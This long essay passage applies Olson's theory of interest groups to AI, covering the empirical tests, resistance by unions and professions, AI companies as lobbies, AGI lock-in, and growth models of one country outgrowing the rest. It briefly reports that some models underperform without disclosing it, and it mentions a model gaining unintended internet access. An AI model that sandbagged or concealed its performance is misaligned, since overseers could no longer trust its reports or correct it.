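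A large group can get around this problem with what Olson called selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or punish those who don't. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and medical and legal associations offer certification and referrals. According to Econlib, the Illinois Farm Bureau sold farmers cheap car insurance and also lobbied for subsidies.

Such arrangements take skill and luck to set up. In Resources' *why both the right and the left have failed*, Olson tells how the future Teamsters leader Jimmy Hoffa unionised a warehouse when a load of ripe strawberries arrived on a hot day and the owners could not wait. But organisations rarely close once they exist, because their officers want to keep their jobs. A country that avoids violent upheaval should therefore keep accumulating them.

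These groups can do great damage because they bear so little of it. If a group has a share s of national income, wins an amount G for its members, and reduces national output by L, then

group's net gain = G − s × L

A group with 1 percent of national income bears about 1 percent of the loss it causes society, so it comes out ahead unless that loss is more than 100 times its gain.

| Group's share of national income | Loss to society at which the group stops gaining, per $1 it wins |
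|---|---|
| 1% | $100 |
| 10% | $10 |
| 50% | $2 |

When many groups behave this way, they can all end up poorer. Suppose that 100 groups, each with 1 percent of national income, each win a privilege worth $1 billion that costs the country $5 billion of output. Each group gains $1 billion from its own privilege, pays about $1 billion towards the other groups' privileges, and bears $5 billion of the $500 billion total loss, so it ends up about $5 billion worse off. But if only one group gave up its privilege, it would lose $1 billion and recover only $50 million.

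The table also shows why Olson expected very broad groups, which he called "encompassing", to behave better. Sweden avoided both world wars and kept its lobbies, yet its economy grew well after 1945. Olson explained this by arguing that practically all its unionised manual workers belonged to one organisation, so its members would have borne much of any damage it did to the economy.

A tariff or a price-fixing agreement makes a country poorer but does not necessarily lower its growth rate from then on. Olson therefore explained slow growth separately, and this explanation is the part of his theory that matters most for AI. He argued that organised groups decide slowly, because their members have to agree, and that they resist new technologies and the movement of workers and capital to new uses.

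Olson thought that dictatorship and Allied occupation had destroyed the special interests of Germany and Japan. Both countries enjoyed economic miracles once they had a stable legal order. Britain, with the longest history of stability and freedom from invasion, grew more slowly than any other developed democracy. Within the United States, the old industrial states of the Northeast and Midwest declined while the West and the defeated South grew.

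He did not recommend losing a war, and a country could instead expose its groups to competition from places they did not control. In early modern Europe, merchants and craftsmen escaped the town guilds by setting up in the countryside. After 1868, Japan grew quickly while treaties that the Japanese found humiliating limited its tariffs to 5 percent.

### What the tests found

Using statistics from the American states, Olson found that older states had more union members and that states with more union members grew more slowly. In *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?* (1988), Oates and Wallis checked this with data from the whole twentieth century instead of the 1960s alone. They found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly. Only one version of their test supported Olson, and it assumed that people moved between states entirely for the reasons in his theory. People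 also move for jobs in new industries, cheap land or warm winters, and the data do not distinguish them from people who move to escape unions and regulations.

Comparisons between countries have supported the theory more. Lane and Ersson (1986), in *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth*, studied the rich democracies between 1960 and 1983. They used an index of how long each country's political institutions had lasted without a major break, and controlled for each country's wealth in 1957, since poorer countries can catch up. The age of a country's institutions predicted its average growth better than any other single factor they tried, including the size of its government.

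But this result includes little evidence about the interest groups themselves. Lane and Ersson found only a weak link between union membership and growth, and almost none after 1970. They ended by asking what institutional sclerosis could be if neither unions nor wealth accounted for it. Germany also fits Olson's theory poorly, because it was already among the slowest-growing countries in their data. If lobbies take generations to accumulate, they should not have ended the German miracle so soon. Faster growth after a war may simply be recovery, which ends once a country has rebuilt.

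Unger and van Waarden (1999) challenged the theory in *Interest associations and economic growth* by counting interest groups. The number of British unions peaked in 1920 and had fallen by three-quarters by 1985, mostly through mergers, while the average union grew from about 1,300 members in the 1890s to 27,000. Swedish and Dutch unions followed the same pattern.

Defeat did not rid Germany of its old interest groups either. In 1985 the average German business association was 67 years old, compared with 58 in Britain. This figure includes the years of direct predecessors, so it treats an association that the Nazis dissolved and its members later refounded as a survivor. Governments also created many associations during wars, because they needed help rationing raw materials and organising production. After 1945 Germany had four national union federations instead of eight. War may therefore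 have helped Germany by making its groups broader, which fits Olson's argument about encompassing groups but contradicts his account of how countries get them.

Unger and van Waarden also argue that groups can be good for growth, for instance by training workers and sharing research. They classified 14 countries by how much the government left to industry associations. From 1950 to 1994, countries that left a lot to associations grew by an average of 3.4 percent a year, and those that left little grew by 3.0 percent. They report 3.1 percent for the middle group, though their figures for the individual countries in that group average about 3.3. Such small differences do not prove that associations help, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that they do serious harm.

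Their most provocative example is a cartel of Dutch builders, who met before bidding for a contract and decided which of them would get it. Yet Dutch building prices were among the lowest in Europe, and the builders' profits were smaller than those in Germany, which prosecuted such cartels. A parliamentary inquiry in 2002 weakened the example by exposing widespread secret price-fixing in the Dutch construction industry, after the authorities had banned the open version.

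*Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman, 2007) reviewed more than 50 studies from the theory's first 25 years and judged the theory "generally but certainly not universally supported". Only a handful of the studies had tested directly whether groups accumulate in stable societies. Most compared stability with growth without counting the groups, as Lane and Ersson had done. *Interest Groups and Investment* (Coates and Heckelman, 2003) did count them, in 42 countries, and found that they reduced investment in the rich ones. *Special Interest Groups and Growth* (Hager, 2020) combined the conflicting results statistically and concluded that the theory was too complex for such methods to settle.

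A more recent estimate relies on part of what Olson wanted to prove. *The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, uses the age of American states to estimate the effect of regulation. It concludes that a 10 percent increase in restrictions cuts a state's growth by about a seventh, so a state growing at 2 percent a year would slow to about 1.7 percent. This method works only if a state's age affects its growth through regulation alone. In Olson's theory, age also affects growth through price-fixing and restrictive work practices, so the estimate may include damage that regulation did not cause.

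Olson's account of incentives holds up well, and it explains why governments so often keep policies that do more harm than good. But the evidence does not show that every stable country slows down as interest groups accumulate, as he predicted. Groups merge as well as multiply, wars can strengthen them, and the United States has grown steadily for the past 150 years without a revolution or a foreign occupation. Organised interests can still delay a particular technology, sometimes for decades.

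### Groups that AI could weaken

A union's power depends on how much a strike costs the employer. If a strike that stops all production costs a company $10 million a day, AI that keeps 70 percent of the work going would cut the loss to $3 million, and the company would pay less to end the strike. Professions that rely on scarce expertise could lose power in the same way. People already ask chatbots medical and legal questions without consulting a licensed professional, much as customers once bought cloth from villages where the town guilds had no authority.

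AI could also make it easier for governments to find and remove privileges. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency had built an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and mark half of them for removal. Earlier that year, Britain's competition authority said it was testing AI that searched public contract bids for signs of collusion, which Dutch builders had hidden for years.

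However, bad rules have usually been harder to repeal than to find. Each special-interest law has beneficiaries who will fight for it, although Olson thought governments could simply repeal such laws once enough people accepted his diagnosis. A list of 100,000 regulations to remove gives the beneficiaries of every rule on it a reason to organise at the same time. The list would also include rules that protect the public, and an AI tool might not recognise them as such.

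Olson's formula suggests that a group can still gain from blocking AI even when the rewards for adopting it become large. Suppose a group with 1 percent of national income gains $1 billion by keeping a technology out, and this costs the country $5 billion. If better AI raises the cost to $50 billion, the group's share of the loss rises from $50 million to $500 million, which is still less than the $1 billion it gains.

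The larger loss does make it easier to pay the group to give way. The country could offer $2 billion, twice what the group gains by blocking, and still be $48 billion better off. But a group that has given up its power to block can't force a later government to keep paying. Generous payments would also encourage other groups to organise and demand the same. So AI increases what a country can gain from reform but doesn't make reform much easier.

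### Professions, unions and towns that can refuse

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which studies debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, argues that parties can respond to AI before people lose their jobs. They can promote adoption, or attach conditions to it, give workers more say and slow it down.

The professions have the strongest tool for resisting AI, because the law already reserves some work for them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that licensing in medicine, law and accounting makes replacing people with AI more expensive than a comparison of wages and software prices would suggest. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative tasks. The state's social workers' association supported the law, which protects its members from a cheap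 competitor. Olson's theory explains why therapists would want such a law, but it doesn't show that the law is bad. Chatbots had given dangerous answers to people in distress, so the law may also protect patients.

Some unions have won similar protection through contracts. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a new contract in February 2025. It raises wages by 62 percent over six years and bars fully automated port equipment until 2030. The dockworkers won these terms because the ports could not run without them, and they used that leverage to delay the automation that would remove it. Video game performers, who ended a strike of nearly a year in July 2025, won weaker protection. Companies must get their consent before using AI to copy their voices or movements, so performers can charge for the copies but cannot keep the technology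 out of the industry.

Even a narrow restriction on automation can limit growth considerably if it covers a necessary step, just as the rest of a programmer's work limits the gain from faster coding. If the law reserved 10 percent of a job for people, output could rise at most tenfold. Growth forecasts often leave out such limits. For instance, *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation could speed up growth, does not include rules that would restrict the automation of lawyers' and judges' work, though its developers hope to add them.

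Professional associations might also help a country adopt AI well. If AI takes over the routine work from which young lawyers and engineers learn, there may later be too few experts to check its output. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) suggests that professional associations could experiment with new forms of training, and that governments could subsidise firms that keep training juniors. This is close to the useful role that Unger and van Waarden found for European industry associations. Governments would need to take some care that subsidising training does not also give the association control over who may practise.

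Towns can block the data centres that AI software runs on, though not the software itself. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American data-centre projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, though most were only delayed. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project linked to Amazon after residents objected to its water and power use. The developer then pursued it just outside the city with a different cooling system.

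Residents who oppose a data centre are usually trying to avoid harm, whereas a guild tries to raise its members' incomes. They bear almost all the noise and some of the higher electricity prices, while the benefits go to users and shareholders everywhere. A company that offers enough local tax revenue or cheaper power can often win them over, if they trust it to keep its promises. National politics may now matter more. Reuters reported in November 2026 that investors feared the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction.

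### When lobbying costs almost nothing

AI could help the large, scattered groups that Olson thought would never organise. Suppose a policy would save each of a million consumers $100, and a letter from one of them has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the matter. The letter is worth a tenth of a cent to its author, far less than the time it takes to write. If an AI assistant could write it for less than that tenth of a cent, it would be worth sending, and consumers might start to lobby without anybody leading them.

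Established groups can use the same tools, and so far they have more reason to. In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area rejected rules to phase out gas heaters. According to the Los Angeles Times, it had received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, many of them sent by opponents through an AI-assisted platform. Some of the supposed authors told the regulator they had not written the comments.

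Officials are likely to give letters less weight once anyone can produce them by the thousand. They may then rely more on signals that are still hard to supply, such as campaign donations, technical expertise and personal contact. Small, rich groups have most of these, so cheaper lobbying could leave consumers no better off.

Software can also coordinate businesses that are too numerous to collude by themselves. The US Justice Department accused RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, of using their private data to help them avoid competing on price. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. If the accusation was right, the software worked much like the Farm Bureau's car insurance, in that each landlord bought a useful product and got the collective benefit of weaker price competition with it.

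### AI companies as an organised interest

The companies that build frontier models fit Olson's description of a group that organises easily. There are few of them, each has a lot at stake, and they don't need selective incentives to take part in politics. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a network of political committees called Leading the Future. It began with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

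*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology rules made in haste tend to serve the industry. AI companies know far more than their regulators about a technology that changes quickly, and they have more money and stronger motives than the general public. The range of industries a regulator supervises also matters. Unger and van Waarden found that American agencies that supervised a single industry, such as the old railway regulator, often came to serve it, while those that dealt with many, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, could play them off against one another. On this reasoning, an agency that supervised only AI developers would be easier to capture than one that also heard regularly from hospitals, banks and unions.

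But the companies do not always want the same thing. Unger and van Waarden note that the fiercest opponents of a business lobby are usually other businesses. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, putting it in direct opposition to Leading the Future.

Despite this rivalry, people still disagree about who benefits from the rules that Anthropic supports. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "regulatory capture" strategy based on scaring people. Axios reported that he used the phrase again in late 2026 about legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had outlined that November. Amodei's plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger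 model to help build the next one.

One way to judge such proposals is by which companies would bear the cost. If compliance costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $200 million spends a quarter. Such a rule would protect incumbents, whatever its purpose. California's SB 53 of September 2025 largely avoids this problem by applying only to developers of the most powerful models, with stricter duties for those with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic supported the law even though it applies to companies like itself.

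The proposed waiting period would also set the leading labs back more than anyone else. If American labs waited 90 days and Chinese labs did not, a lead of six months could shrink by half, so the wait would be an odd way for incumbents to protect themselves from followers. The leading labs could still benefit from slowing down together, since each would spend less on racing the others. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies on roughly this theory, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the public support of the companies' leaders for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel, because both restrict output.

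Companies that oppose regulation also say they are acting for the public. Many of them want federal law to replace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Olson would have seen some merit in moving decisions to a larger jurisdiction, because guilds that controlled a town could not quickly organise to control a nation. But AI companies already operate nationally and have offices in Washington, so a federal law would weaken local professions and residents' groups much more than it would weaken the companies.

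If AI companies received a large share of national income, they would resemble Olson's encompassing groups and have more reason to care about total output. But total output would no longer be a good measure of how everyone else was doing. A broad union raises output partly through its members' work and wages, whereas the owners of machines that did most of the work could want the economy to grow but care little whether other people shared in the gains.

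### If the state controls the AI

A government that owned the best AI, or could command its use, would depend less on these companies. At present, developers make many of the most important decisions themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its strongest models for 11 days, without a government order, after one of them gained limited internet access. A company less concerned about safety might have continued. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses showed that a company can also refuse what the state wants.

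State control would not end the problem of organised interests, which can also form inside a government. In his last book, Olson compared a secure autocrat to a "stationary bandit", who limits what he steals so that people keep producing. Stalin was such a bandit, taking a great deal of the country's output while keeping people at work. But over the decades, managers, bureaucrats and workers gained control of the state enterprises. By the late 1980s the enterprises passed almost nothing on to the government, and Olson thought communism collapsed mainly because its governments were broke.

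AI might have let Stalin's successors stop this. Soviet managers could hide how much their factories could produce because no ministry could check thousands of them closely. A government with enough AI inspectors could check them all, and the inspectors would not take bribes or cover for old friends. This would address a cause of sclerosis, but only if the inspectors were reliable. Some current models underperform without disclosing it, and copies of one model might all conceal the same thing.

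A state that could supervise everyone so cheaply could also suppress legitimate opposition. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which automation and repression reinforce each other. Olson's stationary bandit limits what he takes because his income depends on other people's work. A ruler whose income came from machines would lose that reason for restraint and have fewer strikes to fear. He might then break up every distributional coalition except his own.

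### Rules that last for ever

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could keep institutions stable for far longer than people ever have. Institutions normally drift because their founders die, their successors have other goals, and each generation reads the old rules differently. Digital information does not have to drift in this way, because a computer can compare several copies and correct errors. They think AGI could pursue a set of goals for millions of years if it was built to hold them and had enough power to defend itself.

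Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how this might work for a constitution. Its designers would train an AGI to understand their intent and give it the power to enforce the constitution. They would store copies of its weights in several places so that no single attack could destroy it. As the AIs enforcing the rules learned and changed, the designers' successors could reload the original AGI to check that these AIs still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to having James Madison and Alexander Hamilton decide every constitutional case themselves. It also mentions immortality as a second route, since death has always limited how long one set of rulers could keep power.

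The argument depends on people being able to give an AGI exactly the goals they intend, which developers can't do reliably even with today's models. It also requires that no outsider can overthrow the system, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a case in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution. A single leading state with strong rivals would not meet this requirement, even if its AGI faithfully upheld its constitution.

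Permanent stability would prevent the upheavals that Olson thought cleared away old privileges. If an AGI enforced today's laws for ever, it would also enforce today's tariffs, licences and tax loopholes. The designers could instead write Olson's remedies into the constitution, by forbidding special-interest laws and requiring the AGI to break up every cartel. But the groups that benefit from existing privileges would take part in writing it, and they would have more reason than ever to lobby, because whatever they won would be permanent.

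A state could thus make its government completely secure and still decline. If its economy grew by 1 percent a year and a rival's by 3 percent, the ratio of the rival's economy to its own would rise about sevenfold in a century. Something like this happened to Venice without AI. Its aristocracy kept its constitution until Napoleon arrived in 1797, long after the city had lost its place in world trade.

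## Whether an AI lead could widen instead of eroding

The boldest claim about AI is that it could let the leading state outgrow its rivals for good. In the earlier example, the leader's military burden starts at 3 percent of its output. If its economy grew to a hundred times the size of the challenger's, the same formula would give a burden of 0.06 percent.

### Growth that keeps speeding up

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country leading in AI, presumably the United States or China, could get this far ahead without attacking anyone. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If they all grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes don't change. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and still would be after a century of equal growth.

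AGI could change this if robots also took over physical work. Today a country can use extra output to buy machines, but it can't quickly turn that output into more workers. With AGI and robots it could, and the extra labour would produce more output, which would pay for more labour. Davidson expects this loop to make the growth rate rise as the economy expands, though he notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

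He illustrates the idea with this formula:

output after t years = Y ÷ (1 − k × Y × t)

Y is the economy's starting output and k is a constant. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical leader with a starting output of 100 and an initial growth rate of 3 percent a year, and to a follower with a starting output of 50.

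| Year | Leader's output | Leader's yearly growth rate | Follower's output | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 250 | 7.5% | 71 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30% | 91 | 11 |
| 33 | 10,000 | 300% | 99 | 101 |

The follower takes the same path as the leader, about 33 years behind. This delay matters more over time because the leader achieves more each year. The formula makes the leader's output infinite a few months after year 33, so it must stop holding before then. But the argument also works with much slower growth. In Davidson's example, a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than a follower's is 14 years ahead when both grow by 3 percent a year. If both economies eventually double every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

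America's lead in AI is much shorter than 14 years; CAISI put it at about eight months in April 2026. Suppose the follower's whole economy were also eight months behind. If output doubled every year, the leader's economy would be only 1.6 times as large as the follower's, but if it doubled every month, the leader's would be 256 times as large. Davidson thinks technology might eventually allow output to double within weeks. A lead of a few months would therefore bring dominance only if growth became that fast before the follower caught up.

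### What could hold the leader back

Countries grow partly by trading with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, those producing the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

He thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise from 25 percent to 73 percent. The same increase would take China from 20 percent to 67 percent. This precedent is weak, because Britain needed four centuries and still produced far less than half of world output. Kennedy estimated that even in 1945, when the war had ruined its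 competitors, the United States had only 40 percent or a little more of the world's wealth and power.

An alliance could start closer to the threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 percent of world output, or 49 percent without Australia.

No country can make everything it needs, either. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to reinvent what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines a break that cuts every country's output to a third and so leaves their shares unchanged. A country would recover in about 19 months if its output doubled every year, but would need almost 48 years if it doubled every 30 years. A leader could therefore cut itself off without a long recovery only after growth had become very fast. It might not have to, because just threatening to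 stop trading could get it better terms of trade.

Davidson finds it more convincing that followers would copy the leader's inventions, especially since the leader's own companies would help them. Most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would earn the most by working with them. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. If several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit, and the robots would be in Germany whoever profited. The American government could ban such deals, but that would make the United States poorer in the short run and send customers to Chinese AI companies.

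In the discussion after the essay, Davidson added that firms like ASML could demand a large share of the gains, because they would only have to wait a few months for the next AI developer to catch up and offer them a better deal.

He therefore thinks the leader could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. An American-led alliance might make that effort against authoritarian countries by extending its current chip controls. A small group that had seized power in a coup and ran the economy with obedient AIs might also make such an effort. A democracy with competing companies and many trading partners would find it much harder.

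A bloc that outgrew the world would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equally rich people outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to take part. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop a bloc with a strong common ideology, or a single country, whose government can prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

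A company would have fewer coordination problems than a country, but it would start much further behind. Davidson imagined a company with a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world had $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasted another nine months, the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's. Davidson estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, so he thought the company would probably fail to catch up. He later thought its chances were better if it went through an intelligence explosion first.

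### Making a temporary lead permanent

A country that had outgrown the rest of the world could still lose its lead once it reached the limits of technology, because followers could then catch up. Davidson suggests that it might by then have taken most of the resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output took 90 percent of the solar system's energy and materials, it could keep that share after losing its technological lead, and so escape decline permanently.

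Space could also increase the leader's share if the first country to arrive could take nearly everything. Davidson leaves open whether it could. He presents expansion into space as peaceful, but the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major powers have joined, forbids states to claim territory there. Other countries might be more willing to let the leader operate solar collectors in space than to let it own the Moon.

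Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and says he is most uncertain about how quickly technology would spread after AGI. He also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

### Three gaps that feed one another

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), an economist at the American research organisation RAND, uses a formal model to compare the forces that widen a lead with those that close it. The paper distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is temporary, from a decisive economic advantage, which economic feedback widens until the follower cannot restore the balance. A decisive economic advantage concerns resources and does not by itself give the leader military control over anyone.

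The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in the quality of its AI (technology), in how widely its economy uses AI (deployment), and in its chips, data centres and energy (hardware). The head start then fades, and three equations determine what happens to the gaps:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − τ × shortage

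change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

In the first equation, λx is the rate at which a technology lead grows or shrinks by itself. If λx is negative, the follower catches up through copying and its own research. At −0.14, for example, the gap would halve in about five years. If λx is positive, the leader uses its better AI to improve its AI still faster, as in an intelligence explosion. The other term, β, measures how much a country improves its AI by using it widely and learning from the results.

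In the second equation, ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use, and λz measures how quickly the follower catches up in deployment. The shortage is the amount by which the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap. When there is a shortage, the τ term slows further deployment, and only the AI that the hardware can run counts towards learning in the first equation.

In the third equation, μ measures how much of its income lead the leader turns into more hardware, while λh measures how quickly the follower builds its own.

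If investment responds quickly to the technology and deployment gaps, the income gap is their sum, or the sum of the technology and hardware gaps when hardware is scarce. If investment responds slowly, part of the effect on income arrives years later, which gives the follower more time. But when hardware is plentiful, this delay does not affect whether the gaps eventually close or grow.

Sytsma ran the model with many different values, since nobody knows the right ones.

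| Symbol | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value, and estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress |
| λz | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh | −0.37 to −0.10 | The time it takes to build chip factories and data centres |
| μ | 0.003 to 0.10 | Spending on AI infrastructure, from roughly today's share of world output to a wartime effort |
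| τ | 0.1 to 0.9 | No direct evidence |
| β and ρ | 0 to 1 | No direct evidence |

### Divergence without an intelligence explosion

A lead can widen in this model even if λx is negative. Suppose β and ρ are both 0.9, λx and λz are both −0.2, hardware is plentiful, and the technology and deployment gaps both start at 1. Learning from use adds 0.9 a year to the technology gap, while copying subtracts 0.2. Better technology adds 0.9 a year to the deployment gap, while the follower's own adoption subtracts 0.2. Both gaps therefore grow by 0.7 a year at first, and faster as they get larger.

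In general, the technology gap grows when β times the deployment gap is larger than what copying removes, and the deployment gap grows when ρ times the technology gap is larger than what the follower's adoption removes. Both can happen at once only if

β × ρ > λx × λz

Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel. It requires enough chips and power to run all the AI that the leader wants to use. When hardware is scarce, better technology no longer leads directly to wider use. The leader instead has to earn more income, spend some of it on hardware, run more AI, and learn from the results. The gaps then grow if

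β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

The μ is on the right because hardware also partly pays for itself by raising the income that buys more of it. This offsets part of the follower's catch-up in hardware. Sytsma calls the result a moat, because a follower with less income cannot afford the hardware it would need to compete.

Sytsma gives values for several scenarios, and three of them have a negative λx. The table checks each one against both conditions.

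| Scenario | β × ρ | λx × λz | If hardware is plentiful | β × μ | λx × (λh + μ) | If hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Gaps grow | 0.09 | 0.02 | Gaps grow |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Gaps close | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Gaps close |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Gaps grow | 0.01 | 0.015 | Gaps close |

In the flywheel scenario, the leader learns a great deal from using its AI. The gaps eventually double about every year if hardware is plentiful, and about every four and a half years if it is scarce. In the scaling wall scenario, AI improves little with use and followers catch up quickly, so the lead disappears.

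In the stable gap scenario, only a shortage of chips and power keeps the lead from growing. Even with that shortage, the gaps take about 32 years to halve, because the forces widening them are almost as strong as the forces narrowing them. Someone who watched the two economies for a decade could easily mistake this slow decline for permanent dominance.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. In 20 to 24 percent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the gaps tended to close. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. From an equal start, that requires the leader to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year. Longer head starts and faster investment made these hundredfold gaps more common but had little effect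 on the share of runs in which the gaps closed.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had an intelligence explosion (a positive λx). Another 80 reached it mainly through reinvestment in hardware. Only two did so through the flywheel alone, because wider use of AI usually led to a shortage of chips. Those with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average, and the others usually took longer.

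These percentages do not tell us how likely the outcomes are. Sytsma drew λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so in 62.5 percent of draws a technology lead feeds on itself by assumption. With the other ranges as they are, a positive λx always makes the gaps grow. The published counts therefore give a rough picture of each group:

| Technology lead | Expected number of runs | Gaps close | Gaps grow, but to less than a hundredfold in income | Hundredfold income gap |
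|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds on itself | 2,500 | None | 22% | 78% |
| Fades by itself | 1,500 | 56% | 38% | 5.5% |

If the chance of self-reinforcement is assumed to be only 10 percent, reweighting these results produces a hundredfold gap about 13 percent of the time, instead of 51 percent. The simulations show which assumptions lead to dominance, but they provide no evidence that those assumptions are right.

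A growing gap need not be large. In the runs where the gap grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income after 20 years averaged about 1.3 times the follower's. Sytsma also measures income per person, so a follower with a much larger population, as China has compared with the United States, could still have the larger economy. Such a lead is hard to call decisive, whatever might happen after another 50 years.

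The most extreme results come partly from the mathematics. The equations measure the gap between the two countries in logarithms, so when the gap doubles, the ratio between them is squared. A leader three times as rich as the other country becomes nine times as rich after one doubling and 81 times as rich after the next. In the flywheel scenario with scarce hardware, this would take about nine years.

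### Trying to stop the leader late

Sytsma also tested two policies that a follower might adopt only once the leader was five times as rich. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and the supplies it needs to expand its hardware. Ecosystem containment keeps the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and restrictions on suppliers. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

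| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial did not prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. The second group contains only about 80 runs, so its percentages are less precise than they look.

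Denial does poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because the assumed policy is mild. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, so a λx of 0.25 falls to 0.19 and the leader keeps pulling away. A blockade or sabotage might lower it much further, but Sytsma did not test such measures.

Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps when it began early and 11.5 percent when it began at the fivefold mark. Without an intelligence explosion, however, strong denial at the fivefold mark was about three times as effective as weak denial, and starting it earlier made little difference.

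It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person could impose such controls. It would need something the leader could not do without, as the Netherlands has with ASML's machines. In practice, the United States controls more of the chip supply and uses that control to hold back China, the follower, and this would tend to widen the gaps.

### Assumptions that favour the leader

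The highest value of λx comes from estimates that automated research could make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma takes a speed-up of four, counts half of software progress as relevant to the technology gap, and assumes that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying. Software efficiency now doubles about every six months, or grows by 1.4 a year in logarithms, so

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

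Sytsma rounds this down to 0.50 and treats it as a plausible value for self-reinforcement, λx. But λx is the extra speed that each unit of existing lead provides. The calculation instead gives the speed at which a leader with automated research would pull away from a follower without it, and that speed could stay the same however large the lead became. The two are equal only when the technology gap is exactly 1, so the estimate does not justify using 0.50 for λx.

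The model also assumes that a follower closes the same fraction of the gap each year, whatever its size. Gilpin would have expected a follower that is further behind to catch up faster, because it has more proven methods to copy. Suppose the gap would otherwise grow by 15 percent a year. If each unit of the gap lets the follower close an extra 5 percent a year, the gap stops growing at 3, when the leader is about 20 times as rich. If each unit adds 15 percent, it stops at 1, when the leader is less than three times as rich. Sytsma acknowledges that catch-up of this kind would turn endless divergence into a large but finite gap.

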